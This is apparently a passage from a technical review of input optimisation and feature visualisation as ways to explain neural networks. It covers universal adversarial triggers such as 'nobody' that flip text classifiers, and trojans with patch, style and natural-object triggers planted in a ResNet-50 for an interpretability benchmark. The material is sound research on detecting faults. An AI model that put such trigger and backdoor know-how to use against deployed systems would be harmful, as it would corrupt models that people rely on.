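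An impossible molecule can still correctly explain a network that has not learned the rules of chemistry. But to predict how the network will respond to real compounds, it is safer to take a real molecule, remove its NO₂ group or replace it with another group that fits, and record how the logits change. Chemists could then make both versions and test them on bacteria, much as Gosai and colleagues tested single-letter DNA changes in cells.

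## Text classifiers

Text poses the same problem for input optimisation as DNA, because there is no word halfway between "good" and "bad". But people can read an optimised text and count how often its words appear with each label in the training data. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used such counts to check a class-level explanation. They searched for triggers, short word sequences that push almost any input towards a chosen class when placed in front of it.

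### Ranking replacement words by gradient

Wallace and colleagues studied two kinds of classifier. One labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other labels pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the second task they used SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

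For a target class c, the search looks for the trigger

t* = arg min over t of average over x of loss([t; x], c)

where x runs over examples of another class and [t; x] is the example with the trigger in front.

The network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let e be the embedding of the current trigger word and g the gradient of the average loss with respect to e. If a word with embedding e′ replaces it, the loss should change by about

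(e′ − e) · g

Suppose the current word is at (0, 0) and g is (−2, 1). The predicted change is −3 − 0.5 = −3.5 for a word at (1.5, −0.5) and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for a word at (−1, 0.5), so the first is the better candidate. Computing g takes one backward pass, and ranking the whole vocabulary then takes one dot product with g per word.

This estimate assumes that the loss is linear between the two words, which may be far apart. The search therefore runs the network on the 20 or 40 best-ranked words and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. It starts from "the" at every position, replaces one word at a time and repeats this on new batches of examples. Because the network only receives real words, the search needs no continuous relaxation.

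In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well this kind of ranking works for units inside a language model. Among the 1,024 best-ranked words, the replacements that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from near the top. The gradient is useful for narrowing the search but unreliable for picking the best single word.

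### Adding one word to a hypothesis

For SNLI, the trigger was a single word in front of the hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues used two networks in the search and kept a third for testing. The table shows how one of the search networks labelled the test pairs, in percent. (The paper's own table swaps the entailment and neutral columns for the neutral pairs.)

| Correct label | Added word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
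|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 89.5 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.1 | 98.4 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | – | 11.7 | 79.7 | 8.6 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 0.1 | 15.8 | 84.0 |
| Contradiction | – | 5.1 | 10.1 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction | impress | 0.2 | 36.0 | 63.8 |

On average, the five best words lowered accuracy by 89 to 90 points on entailment pairs, 64 to 81 on neutral pairs and only 8 to 19 on contradictions, depending on the network. The third network was about as vulnerable as the other two, so the effect isn't limited to the networks used in the search.

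These figures overstate the fault, because a trigger can change the correct answer. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, point out that triggers for inference tasks often invert the meaning of the text. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) gives an example from fact checking, where putting "none" in front of a supported claim produces a claim that the evidence refutes. "Nobody" may do the same here, and a hypothesis that mentions a championship may no longer follow from a premise that doesn't. A stricter test would use pairs in which both sentences naturally contain the trigger, such as "Nobody is on the beach" and "Nobody is on the sand". A network that labels this pair a contradiction is responding to the word alone.

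### Comparing the triggers with word counts

To find out where the triggers came from, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class)) ]

PMI is zero if a word occurs equally often with every label. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90 percent of those containing a certain word are, the word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.9/0.33), or about 1. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count so that a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, does not rank highest.

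They then looked up ten trigger words for each target class in this ranking.

| Target class | Triggers above the 95th percentile | Lowest percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | 97.1 |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | 27.2 |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | 22.1 |

"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. If the triggers were accidents of the search or of the networks' random starting weights, we would expect about one in twenty to rank above the 95th percentile. The counts don't depend on any network and the search never used them, so the agreement is strong evidence that the triggers reflect something the networks learned from the data. Mordvintsev and colleagues could have made a similar check by counting how many of their dumbbell photographs included arms.

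Wallace and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, using words with very high PMI for contradiction as triggers. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced the first network's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5 percent to 2.3, 1.5 and 3.8 percent. The result for "tv" is the most informative, because the word doesn't negate anything. Adding words with a PMI near zero would show how much of the drop comes from putting any word in front of a sentence.

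Later work confirms that SNLI labels can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis got 64 and 72 percent of SNLI right, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three labels. On pairs written by GPT-4, they got 82 and 88 percent right. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "nobody", "no", "not" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction.

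Counts alone would not have been enough, because a pattern that is obvious in the training data may not affect a network's predictions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) selected ten patterns tied to labels in MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI. They had a language model edit each pattern out of sentence pairs while keeping the correct label, then measured how two classifiers' probabilities changed. Nine of the patterns affected a classifier based on BERT, the language model in DEXTER, but only six affected one based on its successor RoBERTa. One pattern with a very strong statistical link to its label affected neither.

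The same test on sentiment classifiers showed no effect for any of 13 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express the label itself. An edit that keeps a review positive will often replace one word of praise with another, so the result doesn't show that the classifier is unaffected by such words.

Adding the trigger "nobody" shows that the word can be enough to change the label, while editing it out of sentences where it occurs naturally shows whether the network depends on it there.

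### Between the class and the example

A trigger is a class-level explanation, but unlike an optimised image, it has to be computed over a set of real examples. Most of each input comes from a real example, so only the trigger can be unrealistic.

Averaging over examples also means a trigger has to work whatever text follows it, so it can't show a pattern that depends on the rest of the input. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is why their triggers rarely turned other pairs into entailments. Networks tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and no fixed word can increase the overlap for every pair. Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns could refer to both sentences at once, and the three that described overlap affected both BERT and RoBERTa.

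The limit of one word probably matters too. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, applied Wallace and colleagues' method with eight words and reduced accuracy on contradictions from 79.8 to 23.0 percent. The trigger was "human humans initiate accomplishment energies near objects near". "Near" and "objects" are among the words with the highest PMI for entailment, so the model may have labelled many of the contradictions as entailment, but Song and colleagues report only the accuracy.

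### Unreadable strings

For the film reviews, Wallace and colleagues banned a list of sentiment words, because otherwise the search would return words like "amazing". This makes sense for finding faults, but it rules out the most natural answer to what the network associates with praise. With the ban in place, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy on negative ones from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. For a network that reads words letter by letter, it returned "u^{b", which lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 89.1 to 51.5 percent.

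These strings are the text equivalent of off-manifold optima. Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times each in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. With so few examples, the network could have learned to associate "fiennes" with the negative class from a few negative reviews, or training may hardly have constrained its response to the word. Wallace and colleagues give no PMI for these words. Looking up the sentences that contain them would help distinguish the two explanations.

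According to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), optimised inputs to language models also consist mostly of words rarer than those in natural text, and they produce distinct activations inside the models.

An unreadable string can still be informative because each word has a meaning, unlike a pixel in an image of static. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised whole five-word inputs for a network trained on 566,435 photo captions. One part of the network predicted the next word and another predicted visual features of the scene. They first optimised the embeddings directly, but the results were far from real words, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the closest one. Using the Gumbel-softmax, as DEXTER also does, solved this and produced inputs with higher activations than the best five-word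 excerpts from the captions.

For the next word "race", the best piece of a caption, "finish line at a horse", scored 9.5. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which scored 13.3. It is not a sentence, but it shows that the network also associates "race" with motorbikes, which the piece of caption does not show. The optimised inputs for the visual part rarely contained words like "a" and "the", so Poerner and colleagues concluded that this part does not respond to them. Captions could not have shown this because they nearly always include such words.

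### Fluency as a prior

One way to get readable text is to search through a text generator, as others have done with image generators. Song and colleagues adjusted the generator's starting noise and kept it close to its initial value. Their trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0 to 27.0 percent, while an eight-word trigger found without the generator lowered it to 15.5 percent. People judged 44 percent of their triggers to be natural, compared with 23 percent of the unconstrained ones and 83 percent of real text. However, the generator may have supplied some of the words only to complete the phrase. Deleting words one at a time would show which ones lower the accuracy.

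Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a fluency term to the objective instead. They studied Pythia-12B, a language model, which is in effect a classifier with one class for every possible next word or word piece. For a text t, they maximised

f(t) − λ × average of [−log p(word | the words before it)]

where f is the score under study and p is the language model's own probability for each word. The average is the cross-entropy, and its exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

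To explain the class "dog", they set f to the logit for "dog" minus the highest other logit, and banned the word "dog" from the text. Three of the results were:

| Optimised text | Perplexity | f |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 94 | 1.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 3.2 |
| canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The | 18,840 | 4.6 |

Which of these is best depends on λ. The cross-entropies are 4.5, 5.3 and 9.8, so the first text scores best on the objective if λ is above about 2.7, the third if λ is below about 0.3, and the second in between. Thompson and colleagues saw no reliable way to choose λ in advance, so their method keeps eight texts, each with its own λ, and returns the whole range. The most fluent text isn't necessarily the most informative. Here a reader learns more about the class from "canine" than from "rile your".

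They also studied a hidden unit that responds to phrases such as "for example". The search showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie example", which would be very hard to find in a corpus. At ordinary levels of fluency, the optimised texts activated the unit somewhat more strongly than the strongest examples from 500 million word pieces of real text. But the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts, so single searches often stopped at poor local maxima. Below an activation of 5, the unit also responded to many unrelated texts, which someone who looked only at the optimised texts would miss.

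### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly apply the method to features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's hidden activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 205 such features. It regularly had a second model rewrite the words that contributed least, which helps the search escape local maxima. For 97 percent of the features, this gave a higher activation than the strongest corpus example. It also corrected one misleading label by showing that the feature responded mostly to the number "1".

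However, their limit on fluency was loose. They accepted cross-entropies of up to 9 (a perplexity of about 8,000), while Thompson and colleagues treated 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as the upper limit for ordinary text.

Graham and colleagues also edited one sentence in a story so that a language model would continue it with a chosen word. In a story about a healthcare plan, the target was "rash", meaning hasty, but the search inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made the word likely in its medical sense. The class included every sense of the word, so the medical sense was a genuine part of it.

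Cardoso and colleagues question whether a fluency term helps. On 50 mostly difficult features of a small language model, stronger penalties lowered the activations. Three raters then judged how clearly optimised texts showed the pattern behind each of 60 features. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to clarity, while texts with higher activations were generally clearer (a correlation of 0.65). The paper's own method, which starts from several independent groups of texts, did better than either version of the simpler search. Some gibberish may therefore come from searches that stop too early, not from the lack of a prior. However, one rater was an author, and the authors had written the pattern descriptions.

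When the input is one word, scoring every candidate avoids local maxima. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks one-word answers to a question by their scores from each of ten reward models, which are networks that rate language models' answers. The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) replaces the separate search for each feature with a trained text generator. The generator takes a direction in a language model's hidden activations and writes text, and its training rewards text whose activations point in that direction. The generated texts were about as fluent as real passages. A judge model correctly picked the concept behind a direction from ten candidates 96 percent of the time when shown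 eight generated texts, compared with 61 percent when shown eight corpus examples.

The generator did worse when the aim was to describe everything a feature responds to. Another language model wrote descriptions of 512 features. Those based on generated texts covered 38 percent of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 percent for those based on corpus examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since the training rewards only the closest match. Choosing more varied texts from the generator's output did not close the gap.

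## Experiments on whether optimised images help people

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to new inputs. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a language model to make such predictions for text. Researchers have tested how well people make them for images. The researchers can compute every activation, so they can check each prediction.

### Choosing between two photographs

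Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared optimised images with photographs as explanations of hidden units in GoogLeNet. They made the optimised images with the method and settings from *Feature Visualization*. Each question concerned one feature map:

1. The participant sees nine images that activate the map strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These reference images are either all optimised or all photographs. In a control condition there are none.
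2. Two new photographs appear in the middle of the screen, one from each end of the map's range of activations over 50,000 photographs.
3. The participant chooses the photograph they expect to activate the map strongly.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 feature maps, where guessing would give 50 percent correct. They got 82 percent right with optimised images, 92 percent with photographs and close to 50 percent without reference images. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimised images, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

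The optimised images clearly helped, but the photographs, which the team meant as a simple baseline, helped more. Feature maps that researchers had picked as easy to interpret did not give significantly better results than random ones, so the gap doesn't come from an unlucky choice of maps. In a second experiment with 23 people, the 10 experts did no better than the 13 others. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 64 percent for optimised images and 73 percent for photographs. With all 18 references, it was 72 percent for optimised images and 91 percent for photographs.

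The reference photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, since they and the correct answer came from the same small group of strongly activating photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural inputs, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict responses to photographs. But the test can't detect one mistake that optimised images are supposed to prevent. If a unit responds to the grass in photographs of sheep, a participant who thinks it responds to the sheep will still choose the right photograph almost every time.

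### Predicting the effect of a covered region

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different region. One square was where it lowered the unit's activation most, and the other was where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

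The team tested 18 units of GoogLeNet, with 50 online participants in each of five conditions. Participants saw optimised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except the region that affected the unit most, or no references. The table compares the results with those of the earlier task, which the team also repeated online. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, and chance is 50 in every row.

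| Task | Optimised images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 people | 82 | 92 | near 50 |
| Two photographs, 23 people, 18 references | 72 | 91 | – |
| Two photographs, 23 people, one reference | 64 | 73 | – |
| Two photographs, 260 people online | 65 | 84 | – |
| Covered regions, 250 people online | 67 | 66 to 67 | 60 |

In the covered-region task, people did better with any kind of reference than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, 60 percent correct means they knew it 20 percent of the time, and 67 percent correct means 34 percent. Two simple rules that don't depend on the unit, one leaving the main object uncovered and the other covering the less varied region, were each correct about 63 percent of the time.

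The blurred photographs are close to an example-based attribution, because they show which region drives the unit. They did no better than plain photographs, so finding the right region in the references wasn't the only difficulty.

Online participants may not have tried very hard, but the two lead researchers answered all the questions themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than they did. The square is a more serious problem. It was 90 pixels wide, or 40 percent of the image's width and 16 percent of its area. Supporters of optimised images expect them to show whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to the whole face, and a square this large will often cover both. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for optimised images, but it could have missed a small,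 precise one.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and included vision transformers and networks trained on 400 million captioned images.

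For every network, people were right about 80 percent of the time with photographs as references, and less often with optimised images. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand, and the newest designs were harder to understand than GoogLeNet.

One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. With optimised images, people predicted activations significantly better for this network than for the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than for any other network except GoogLeNet. So the clearer images that Engstrom and colleagues reported for such networks help people predict activations, though photographs still helped far more.

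The comparison between networks is less reliable for optimised images than for photographs. Researchers had developed the method largely on GoogLeNet, which may partly explain GoogLeNet's good score. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit but couldn't retune everything. Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier form works poorly on some large networks, so a better method might have narrowed the gap.

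For two of the networks, the team then made the task harder by choosing less extreme photographs. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to 50 percent with optimised images. People had therefore learned little from the optimised images about the units beyond their most extreme responses.

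This test would be unfair if moderately activating photographs showed a different facet from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that each unit's activations form a single smooth peak, with no separate group at the top. However, a single peak can contain several facets. In the earlier example of a dog unit, close-ups had an average activation of 10 and profiles 8, both with a standard deviation of 1. Mixing equal numbers of the two gives a single peak at 9. Missing facets could therefore explain part of the drop, but an explanation that leaves out a facet is incomplete and should score lower.

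Another objection is that networks may spread a feature over many units, which would make any picture of a single unit hard to understand. The team answers that people did better than chance. This shows that some units respond to something recognisable, but not that single units are the best thing to explain.

### From hidden units to classes

People need much less help with a class than with a hidden unit, because a class has a name. Anyone can guess that a photograph of a dumbbell will get a higher "dumbbell" score than one of a teapot. In Görgün and colleagues' covered-photograph study of four class outputs, participants gave 90 percent correct answers even with the weakest method, compared with 67 percent for hidden units in the similar task above.

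The MACO study with 174 people also used class outputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that both the kind of image and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. Optimised images can therefore help with classes too, if the method is good enough. But none of the study's four conditions used photographs as references, so the study can't show whether photographs would have helped more. They probably would have if the task was only to predict responses to other photographs, because the references would again resemble the photographs in the questions.

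A more useful question about a class is what raises its score besides the object it is named after. The name "dumbbell" already suggests that dumbbells raise the score, so a good explanation should reveal what the name doesn't, such as that arms also raise it. A test can't measure whether an explanation does this if its photographs always show arms and dumbbells together.

Other recent studies use different tasks but don't settle the question. Görgün and colleagues also asked people to rate how well optimised images of a hidden unit matched photographs that activate it strongly, so the ratings measure resemblance rather than correct prediction.

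Participants in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders for six image networks. Clicking is more precise than choosing between two large squares, and asking for a free description gives participants no hints. However, they saw a visualisation of each feature together with strongly activating photographs and heat maps, so their answers can't show how much the visualisation helped.

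### Planting faults in a network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether explanations reveal something unexpected about a class. They planted trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger is present. Participants had to find the trigger themselves, whereas those who rated DEXTER's reports first learned about the classifiers' known bias.

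The team planted 12 trojans by training the network for two more epochs on ImageNet with some altered or relabelled photographs. There were four of each kind:

- A patch is a small picture pasted onto a photograph. A smiley face, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- A style changes the texture of the whole photograph. Giving a photograph the look of elephant skin makes the network answer "ice cream".
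- A natural trigger is an object that was already in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

Half of the patches and styles work only on images of one class. For example, a green star makes the network call a wallet an orangutan. On new photographs, the patches succeeded 92 to 98 percent of the time, the styles 82 to 100 percent, and the natural triggers 31 to 43 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 points, so a normal accuracy test would not raise suspicion.

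### Attribution with the trigger in the photograph

A heat map cannot highlight a smiley patch if none of the available photographs contains one. Casper and colleagues therefore tested the attribution methods on photographs that contained a patch. This was a large concession to those methods, since anyone who has such a photograph and sees it labelled "bullfrog" has nearly found the fault already.

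They ran 16 methods on 100 photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patches planted. They measured each heat map's correlation with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they used an edge detector as a baseline.

Most methods did not clearly beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's sliding-square method, beat it consistently. Five others, including the plain gradient, were modestly better than it on average.

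The correlation score may favour occlusion, because occlusion marks whole regions at once, which suits a square mask. A 64 × 64 pixel patch covers 8 percent of a 224 × 224 image. A map that marks a tenth of the patch, such as the eyes of the smiley, and nothing else has a correlation of 0.30 with the mask. A map that marks the whole patch and a background area four times as large gets 0.36, although the first map would be more useful to someone looking for the fault.

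The need for examples is also less of an obstacle for natural triggers than for patches. The team relabelled about 1 in 1,500 training photographs for each natural trigger. If forks are equally common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 contain a fork, and the network would label about 10 of those "cicada". Someone looking through the network's mistakes might notice the forks, and a heat map could confirm the suspicion. The team tested attribution only on patches, for which ordinary data contain no such clue.

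### Nine ways to synthesise a trigger

The other methods in the benchmark had only the network and ordinary photographs or an image generator to work with, and no examples of the trigger in action. Casper and colleagues compared nine:

- Four were forms of feature visualisation. They maximised either the logit of the target class or the hidden units with the most influence on it, and built the image either in the Fourier form or with a pattern-generating network like the one used for fooling images.
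- TABOR, a method for recovering trojans, searches for a trigger and penalises its size.
- The adversarial patch method optimises a small picture while pasting it onto random photographs in random places.
- Robust feature-level adversaries are similar patches made by an image generator. The original version adjusts the generator's internal activations for each patch, and a new version retrains the generator.
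- SNAFUE, also new, starts from such patches and looks for natural images with similar hidden activations that also fool the network.

Each method produced ten images per trigger. For each method, a hundred people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be correct 12.5 percent of the time. Another hundred people saw the images from all nine methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

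| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural triggers | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier form, class logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier form, hidden units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Pattern network, hidden units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Pattern network, class logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
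| Adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

In the best single result for plain class-level optimisation, 97 percent of people identified the smiley from images that maximise the "bullfrog" logit through a pattern-generating network. Only 12 percent did when the images were optimised for the same logit in Fourier form. The choice of prior can therefore decide whether an optimised image reveals a fault, even when the network and the target stay the same. The first two prediction experiments also used the Fourier form, so their results may not apply to every kind of optimised image.

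With the pattern-generating network, optimising for the class logit worked better than optimising for the ten most influential hidden units. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through many units together and most of what a single unit responds to is unrelated to the trigger. This is another reason not to assume that findings about hidden units apply to classes.

No method revealed the styles reliably. For some styles, hardly anyone chose the right answer, which is worse than guessing, so the images must have led people to a wrong option.

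### Objections to the benchmark

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis does more than attribution with less data. Their experiments support the claim about data, because synthesis needed no example of the trigger. Whether synthesis does more is harder to judge, because they scored attribution by its correlation with a mask and synthesis by people's answers. A direct comparison would give two groups, one using synthesis and the other attribution, the same network and the same photographs, a few containing the trigger, and measure how many people in each group find the fault.

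The team also acknowledges that 12 trojans is a small sample and that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. But a trojan's strength can't be the only factor, because natural triggers worked least often and were still the type people identified most often with the generator methods, while styles almost always worked yet went unidentified. The format of the options also differed, with words for natural triggers and pictures for patches and styles.

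The benchmark also favours methods whose prior produces recognisable objects, such as an image generator trained on photographs, because the team chose triggers that most people would recognise. A network may also have faults that depend on a texture or pattern without a name, which such a generator might never produce. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes the benchmark as a basic sanity check and states that not all real faults resemble trojans.

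### The competition

The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to beat the 49 percent in the table's last row on the same 12 questions. Yun and colleagues improved the retrained generator, and their entry set a new record.

There was also a challenge without multiple choice. The network contained four more natural triggers that the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could use any means to guess them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, list the guesses:

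| Method | Spoon, labelled "lawn mower" | Carrot, labelled "drum" | Chair, labelled "coho salmon" | Potted plant, labelled "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved generator | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

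This answers part of the objection to multiple choice, because the entrants had no list of options. However, they were specialists and knew that each class had a planted natural trigger.

Prototype Generation is the closest to ordinary input optimisation. It changes pixels directly, with a weak prior, and still found three of the four triggers. But its developers had to maximise a measure of cosine similarity instead of the logit, because maximising the logit tended to produce the ordinary features of the class and hide the trojan. In a linear classifier, for example, if mower features have three times the weight of spoon features, the optimised image contains three times as much mower as spoon. FEUD penalises resemblance to the target class to avoid this, then uses a diffusion model to make the trigger clearer.

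TextCAVs estimates how sensitive a class is to concepts named in words, instead of producing images. It then ranks the concepts by how much more sensitive the faulty network is to them than a clean one is. The improved generator also used a clean network for comparison, so both methods with four correct guesses relied on a version of the network without the fault, which is often unavailable in practice. Their success still supports the earlier suggestion to compare two classifiers instead of interpreting the images from one.

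Every answer except the planted trigger is also counted as wrong. SNAFUE's answer for the punching bag trojan, "boxing gloves", was therefore counted as wrong. But gloves often appear with punching bags, so the network may well have learned that association from ordinary photographs. If so, SNAFUE found a real spurious feature.

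## Whether networks process optimised images like photographs

In several of the experiments with people, photographs helped more than optimised images. One possible reason is that networks process the two differently. An optimised image might reach a high "dumbbell" logit without activating the hidden units that photographs of dumbbells activate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on an ordinary classifier. They also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest is generally not enough to predict its other values.

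### The similarity check

They used Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and made images for its output units because each is meant to respond to a known class. They made ten images for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using the Fourier-form method from *Feature Visualization*. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding those the network misclassified.

The check uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the activations that two images cause in the same layer. This correlation depends only on the order of the activations. If one image gives four units the activations 0.1, 2, 5 and 1, and another gives them 3, 20, 90 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same. Ignoring size makes sense because an optimised image can activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. For example, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE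 v2* reports that an optimised image activated the face region of its brain model about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did.

For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues computed three average correlations:

- a, between photographs of the same class
- b, between photographs of different classes
- c, between optimised images and photographs of the same class

They then put c on a scale where b is 0 and a is 1:

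score = (c − b) / (a − b)

With invented values of a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and c = 0.22, the score is 0.2. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the comparison used a sample.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, an optimised image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

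The rise at the end is unsurprising, because the search increases the activation of a unit in the last layer, which depends on the layers just before it. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can arise in different ways. They would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. But units in the middle of the network respond to parts of objects, so a good optimised image of a cat should activate some of the same units as a photograph of one. They conclude that these optimised images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

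### What a low score can mean

A reviewer asked whether the optimised images score badly only because they are unlike the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues recomputed a and b with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most networks, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. Even in these collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than the optimised images were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

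This comparison rules out a mild shift in the data as the explanation. However, it is between unfamiliar photographs, while the check compares an unfamiliar kind of image with familiar photographs. Drawings or paintings of the ten classes would be a better control. If the network labelled the drawings correctly but they still scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be weaker evidence against optimised images.

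Differences in layout may also lower the correlation, which compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. Photographs tend to show one object near the middle, whereas optimised images often contain scattered pieces of an object. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the low correlation comes from layout.

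An optimised image can score badly because it isolates what the class depends on. Suppose a layer has units for wool, grass, sky and metal, and the "sheep" logit depends only on wool. A photograph of a sheep gives these units activations of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and an optimised image gives them 9, 0, 1 and 2. The rank correlation between the two sets of activations is only 0.2, although the optimised image activates the wool unit most strongly.

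Geirhos and colleagues point out that a misleading image can also pass the check. If a unit responds to grass and its optimised image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image will pass without revealing that the cow is irrelevant. They therefore describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for an image to be trustworthy. The sheep example suggests that passing isn't always necessary either, at least when the aim is to find out what raises a score.

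The check covered one method and one network, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. At about the time the check first appeared, Fel and colleagues measured how far each class image lay from photographs of its class in the intermediate layers of two vision transformers and a ResNet. The distances were between 1815 and 1837 for the Fourier form and between 1097 and 1473 for their own method, MACO. MACO's images were therefore closer to the photographs, but Fel and colleagues gave no distances for real photographs, so it is unclear how much of the gap remained.

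### Starting the search from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) ran the check on a new method. The search starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the logit or hidden activation of interest, and h lists the activations in an early layer. At each step, the program applies the same random crops and noise to both images before comparing them. Without the second term, new patterns spread over the whole picture. If the term compares pixels instead of activations, the search makes only faint changes, much like those in an adversarial example.

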